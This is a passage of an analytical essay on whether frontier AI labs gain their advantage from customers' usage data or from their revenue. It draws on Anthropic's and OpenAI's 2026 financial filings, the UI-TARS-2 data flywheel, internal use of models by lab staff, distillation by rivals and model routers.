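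Narayanan and Kapur estimate that if AI companies have to recover $4–8 trillion of investment in five years at a net margin of 5%, they would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. They therefore expect the labs to move into products that customers can't easily replace. They compare an agent that works with every team in a company to an employee whom the company effectively can't fire. The agent accumulates notes on past decisions, indexes of documents, custom procedures and tests, and another lab's model would start without any of these, even if it were just as capable.

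This kind of lock-in comes from within-user learning, which doesn't require the lab to train on anyone's data or change the general model. A ban on training would stop a customer's records from helping its competitors, but it wouldn't stop the lab from raising its price once the customer depends on the agent.

Narayanan and Kapur also see limits to the labs' power. Much of the data that could tie a customer to an agent is in established business software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP, which have little reason to let a lab take over. If they refuse, they may keep the gain themselves. Open standards could also make agents easier to swap, and experienced buyers will ask for a way to leave before they sign.

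The Data Act may also help, because it requires many cloud providers to assist customers who want to switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. A customer could probably take its documents and the model's answers with it, but perhaps not the weights of a tuned model if the provider treats them as a trade secret. Customers that want to keep the gain therefore need to negotiate both a ban on training and the right to take the agent's notes, tests and procedures with them, in a form that another provider's agent can use.

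## How much of the frontier labs' progress depends on outside use?

An insurer that forbids an AI lab to train on its files still pays to use the model. The evidence that customers' payments help build the next model is stronger than the evidence that their data does, largely because Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### What customers' money buys

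These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimated the last two rows from the accounts.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
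| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $10.8 billion, about 66% of its revenue, left after paying for serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. That was nearly twice what it spent on computing for training, research and internal use. After this computing, salaries and other expenses, the company had an operating loss of $693 million.

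A year earlier, Anthropic's computing cost 201% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so investors must have covered at least half of it. Anthropic also buys much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Customers in 2026 were therefore partly paying for capacity that Anthropic had ordered when it still depended on investors.

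Computing costs have since kept pace with revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and a rise in computing costs of $14.4 billion, or 329%, for the nine months to September. This implies that computing cost about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half.

Investors have paid for surprisingly little of this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The reserve is still useful because suppliers are more likely to sign long contracts with a company that can pay in a bad year. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, Anthropic has committed to spend about $900.9 billion, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September. Its revenue in October was equivalent to $81 billion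 a year. If partners' fees and marketing take the same share as before, about $66 billion of that would be left, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it has committed to spend. Unless its revenue keeps growing, Anthropic will have to use investors' money.

Customers and investors also overlap. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, report that five customers that Anthropic didn't name supplied about a quarter of its revenue.

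If losing this income had halved a model's effective computing power, its score would have fallen by about 4.5 points on the index that Cunningham and colleagues use, over a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The drop would have been smaller if investors had made up for the lost income.

### Where investors still pay

Investors can cover a large gap between a lab's revenue and its costs, at least for a while, as they have for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion including employees' pay in shares.

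OpenAI expects $35 billion in revenue in 2026 and expects to use up $45 billion in cash, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. If customers pay roughly when OpenAI records the revenue, their payments cover about 44% of its spending. The rest comes from reserves, which investors largely supplied. The German news report *Presse* (2026) says that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and had more than $100 billion available at the end of September.

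OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion and another $40 billion of cash use in 2027, which would raise the customers' share to about 72%. The revenue forecast looks optimistic, because OpenAI would have to average more than twice its recent rate throughout 2027. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

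The two labs' revenues are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI's sales are therefore closer to Anthropic's than they appear. The accounting difference shouldn't affect their losses much, because Anthropic records its partners' fees as a cost.

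So two labs with models of similar quality depend on their customers' money to very different degrees. But investors fund OpenAI because they expect it to have many more paying customers later, so disappointing use could slow its training even though most of its money comes from investors. OpenAI has cut its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. Google and Meta are less exposed because they can pay for AI research with advertising revenue.

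Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and says that demand has consistently exceeded supply. Its attempts to free capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, so more than a billion people use it each week without paying. Their chats may help with training and some of these users may subscribe later, but serving them uses chips that could be training the next model.

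### Does demand lead to capability?

Labs can also use customers' requests to decide what to train on. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) examined how business users responded to the new GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model families. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's frontier models (its large reasoning models) and 1.4-fold for all models, so the frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold. Users in engineering and IT sent a larger share of their requests to these models than users in sales or administration did.

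The researchers also grouped the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, by department. Across 19 departments, GPT-5.6's improvement over GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.34 with the growth in each department's share of requests to frontier models.

The correlation of 0.34 between departments' benchmark gains and their usage growth is weak. Benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34² ≈ 0.12). If the departments were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there might be no relationship.

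Even a perfect correlation would not show that use makes a model more capable. OpenAI compared a new model's improvement with how much people used its models afterward, and that later use could not have caused the improvement. The most likely explanation for any link is that better models attract more use. Something else might also explain both the improvement and the use. Software is easy to check automatically, which helps labs train models to write it, and engineers may be quicker than salespeople to try new models.

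OpenAI could come closer to an answer by checking whether GPT-5.6 improved most in the departments that had used GPT-5.5 most. A better test would be an experiment in which two teams with the same budget choose training tasks, one from customers' requests and the other from public job descriptions. If the first team's model did better on new work from customers, use would have helped the lab choose its tasks.

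Revenue figures are another sign that quality affects use. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose by about 50%. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. He also mentions Anthropic's data retention rules and a claim that customers use AI less in the summer, so quality was probably only part of the reason.

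### A flywheel without customers

A lab without users can build training environments, pay experts or let a model generate its own data. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did all three for UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The method, which *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) calls a "data flywheel", does not need customers at any step.

In each cycle, the latest version of the agent attempts many tasks, and a check separates the good attempts from the rest. The good ones become examples for fine-tuning, while the rest go into an earlier stage of training that teaches broader knowledge. ByteDance then retrains the model, partly with reinforcement learning, and the new version makes the next batch of attempts.

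ByteDance generated many of the tasks automatically. For example, a program took facts from Wikipedia, removed the most revealing ones and made the rest vaguer, so that the agent had to search several pages to work out who or what they described. Other tasks covered 690 websites and a set of browser games, whose scores a script could read directly. For open-ended tasks with no such check, UI-TARS-2 judged its own attempts. This is risky, since Kongsilp's small model lost nearly all its skill when it judged its own work. ByteDance first trained UI-TARS-2 further as a judge, using human labels.

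ByteDance's paid annotators did much of what users do for other developers. Some installed a recorder on their own computers and thought aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated difficult tasks, while beginners worked out unfamiliar ones by trial and error, which gave the model examples of how people recover from mistakes. Other annotators reviewed each action that the current version of the agent proposed, and either accepted or replaced it. These corrections were on-policy, like those Cursor gets from programmers, but ByteDance could collect them before release.

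ByteDance also had to decide which applications mattered, and it did so using public indicators such as market penetration and usage. It therefore relied on the popularity of other companies' products instead of its own customers' requests.

UI-TARS-2 beat its predecessor on every computer-use and phone-use benchmark for which the report gives both models' scores. On a test of 300 tasks on real websites, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 83.7% to 88.2%. According to the report, each version produces a larger share of good attempts, which speeds up progress, though this effect must fade as the share nears 100%.

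So a developer can build a working loop without customers, although the base model may have learned something from ByteDance's existing users.

Cost alone is unlikely to stop a frontier lab from replacing usage data with tasks written by experts. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and takes five hours to write a task and a reliable way to score it. A hundred thousand such tasks would cost $50 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing for research and internal use in half a year. Knowing which tasks to request is harder. An experienced adjuster can invent a plausible insurance claim, but might not think to include a tenant who sends photographs of the wrong flat or a plumber who issues the same invoice twice.

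### Do the labs with the most users have the best models?

If usage data were decisive, the labs with the most users would usually have the best models. The last column follows Second Thoughts' assessment from the second quarter of 2026.

| Lab | Reach | Records it can often train on | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users | Consumers' chats | Joint leader |
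| Anthropic | Over 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year | Consumers' chats and coding sessions | Joint leader |
| Google | Search, Chrome, YouTube, Android and Gmail | Prompts on the free tier of its Gemini API | Behind the leaders |
| Meta | Its social apps, but under 1 million daily users of its Muse agent | Chats with its AI characters | No leading general model |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Grok and, since August, Cursor | Cursor sessions with Privacy Mode off | Far behind |

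Google is the clearest counterexample. Second Thoughts credited it with enormous amounts of data, money, chips and talent, but judged that it couldn't keep up. In an informal survey of preferred coding tools cited by Second Thoughts, fewer than 1% of respondents chose Gemini. Google may have too little of the right kind of data, since it has far more records of searches and videos than of programmers correcting an agent. This explanation would also fit Anthropic's strength in coding, but it is hard to test because one can always decide after the fact that the winner had the right kind of data.

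The labs' rankings also change faster than their audiences do. Second Thoughts dismissed xAI in the spring, but Grok 4.6 later matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad index. By then xAI had Cursor's data, but also Cursor's engineers and a new training recipe. Meta still had no leading model, even though several of its apps have enormous audiences.

A comparison of only five labs can't separate the effect of users from that of chips, researchers or management. Second Thoughts also describes a wider loop in which early success attracts investment, customers and talented staff. In that loop, a lab with many users could stay ahead because good researchers want to work there, even if it learned nothing from the users' records.

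Counting users in more than one way would help measure how much labs learn from use, because a billion people asking for recipes may teach a lab less about insurance than a few hundred adjusters would. The best comparison would count the hours of work on a particular kind of task that each lab is allowed to train on, but the labs don't routinely publish these figures.

### Improvement before release

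Some models improved greatly before the public could use them. Second Thoughts reports that Claude Mythos broke records on software development benchmarks and was extremely good at finding security bugs. Anthropic had measured these abilities in Claude Mythos Preview before any wide release. OpenAI withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public gave no feedback on that version.

These cases show that a model can become more capable without a large user base of its own. They don't show that the labs could have managed without users, because customers of earlier models had already supplied revenue, complaints and some training data. An unreleased model also has no outside users to generate fresh on-policy data. Cursor's live training needs such data from users, while UI-TARS-2 got it from paid staff.

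A withheld model also earns nothing, but a lab can easily make a few months of progress with data and money it already has. If a lab kept improving withheld models for several years while its older products lost customers, that would be much stronger evidence that outside use is unnecessary.

### The labs as their own customers

A lab's own staff can start using a new model long before anyone else. They can report a fault the same day to the people who trained it, and the lab needs no outside company's permission to keep the records. Many of the staff are also experts who can tell whether an experiment the model has written is good or only sounds convincing.

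Frontier labs have enough employees to provide useful tests. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If each made 50 requests a day, the company would have 265,000 requests a day. An A/B test needs about 78,000 requests in total to detect a gain of 1 percentage point, according to the earlier formula, so that test would take less than a day. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points would take about a month. In practice, both tests would take longer because requests from the same person tend to be similar.

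The loop in which AI helps build better AI is already large by Anthropic's own figures. The company says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. That month, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes "closing the loop" central to its business plan, and the company warns there that rivals will win if it fails.

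Such figures are easy to misread because faster coding speeds up only part of research. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and Claude makes that part ten times as fast. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. The other half, spent choosing experiments, waiting for chips and discussing results, takes as long as before. A model could therefore write nearly all the code without doubling the pace of research, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling.

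The share of code also measures quantity more than value. If an agent writes twice as many lines for the same feature, its share rises without any added benefit. The estimate of how much research Claude leads depends on what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also has an interest in looking advanced to potential investors. It would be more informative to compare how long similar research projects take with and without the newest model, preferably with outsiders judging the results.

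Internal use is also narrow. Anthropic's employees can teach Claude a lot about software and AI research, but few of them process insurance claims or run a hospital ward. If skills in software and AI research transfer well to other work, labs will need less outside usage data. They would still need money, because the more experiments a model designs, the more chips it takes to run them.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

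What a lab learns from use may soon reach its competitors. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. If ChatGPT learns from millions of ratings to answer in a friendly tone, a rival can send it a few thousand questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, without seeing the ratings. Developers can also do this by accident, because the training text they collect from the web includes ChatGPT answers that people have posted.

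From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* argues that special data rarely protect a leader. Human feedback made the original ChatGPT much easier to use, yet every major lab soon offered an assistant with a similar manner. The essay says a working AI product makes it easier to build a rival, because it shows competitors what to build and gives them examples to copy, whereas Facebook's existence makes it harder to build another Facebook. It also mentions that OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models.

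The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Distillation probably explains only part of how open models keep up, since their developers also do original research, read published papers and have their own users. Benchmarks also may not measure the abilities that took the leading developer longest to learn from its customers.

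A short lead can still be valuable. At its October rate, Anthropic would earn $27 billion in four months. If it spends the profit on a better model before its rivals catch up, it can lead for another four months. Copying therefore hurts a lead based on data more than one based on revenue, unless it also forces the leader to cut its prices.

Many customers now use software called a router to divide their work among several models, which puts pressure on the leading labs' prices. Big Technology, a newsletter, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Meta's Muse Spark at $1.25 and $4.25. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost 15 cents with Astra and less than 2 cents with Muse Spark. According to data from the spending-management company Ramp, the share of AI spending going to frontier models fell from 53% at the start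 of August 2026 to 45% by the beginning of September.

This decline is consistent with OpenAI's report of rising requests. OpenAI counted requests to its own models, while Ramp measured spending across suppliers in a single month, before OpenAI released GPT-6 widely. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said the competition was coming from other American models, not from Chinese or open ones.

Routers divide both spending and usage data among labs. If a company splits similar work evenly among three labs, each gets a third of the records but nearly all the same kinds of task, so none gains much of an advantage over the others. If the router sends only the hardest requests to the leading model, that model's lab gets fewer records, but they are probably the most useful kind for improving the model.

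### Are long jobs harder to copy?

The best reply to this argument is that a rival can copy a chatbot's style much more easily than it can copy what an agent learns from long work sessions in real firms. Style is visible in every answer, but an agent's final letter on a water damage claim doesn't show which files the agent opened, which invoice the adjuster rejected or whether the payout was upheld on appeal.

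A competitor could pay for access to the agent, give it invented claims and record every step. Training on those recordings would copy much of what the agent does in those situations. But the competitor has to know which situations to invent, and the valuable ones may be those that only the original developer has seen. The copied agent might also fail to recover from small errors, like a robot trained only on demonstrations. It might handle the first twenty steps of a claim well, then choose the wrong file and be unable to continue correctly.

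From the New World anticipates part of this reply, arguing that the hard part is working out how to collect and use records of hidden business processes, and that the second company to automate a process can learn from the first. That seems right about the design of the software but less convincing about the records, since knowing that records of an insurer's past disputes are valuable doesn't give a competitor access to them.

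The leading labs face the same obstacle with most business customers' files, so they lack most of the data that would be hardest to copy. The reply is strongest for coding, where the labs can train on many individual subscribers' sessions, and for companies that agree to share their records.

UI-TARS-2 suggests that a developer can also teach a model long computer tasks by paying people to do them, though websites and games are more standardised than an insurer's internal systems. Researchers could test whether usage data gives leading labs an advantage by measuring separately how far open models lag in chat, in public coding tasks and in long jobs with private company files. If the lag were four months in chat but two years in claims handling, and the leader had trained on real claims, usage data would be a plausible reason. If the lag were about the same everywhere, rivals would evidently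 be finding other ways to train models for the work.
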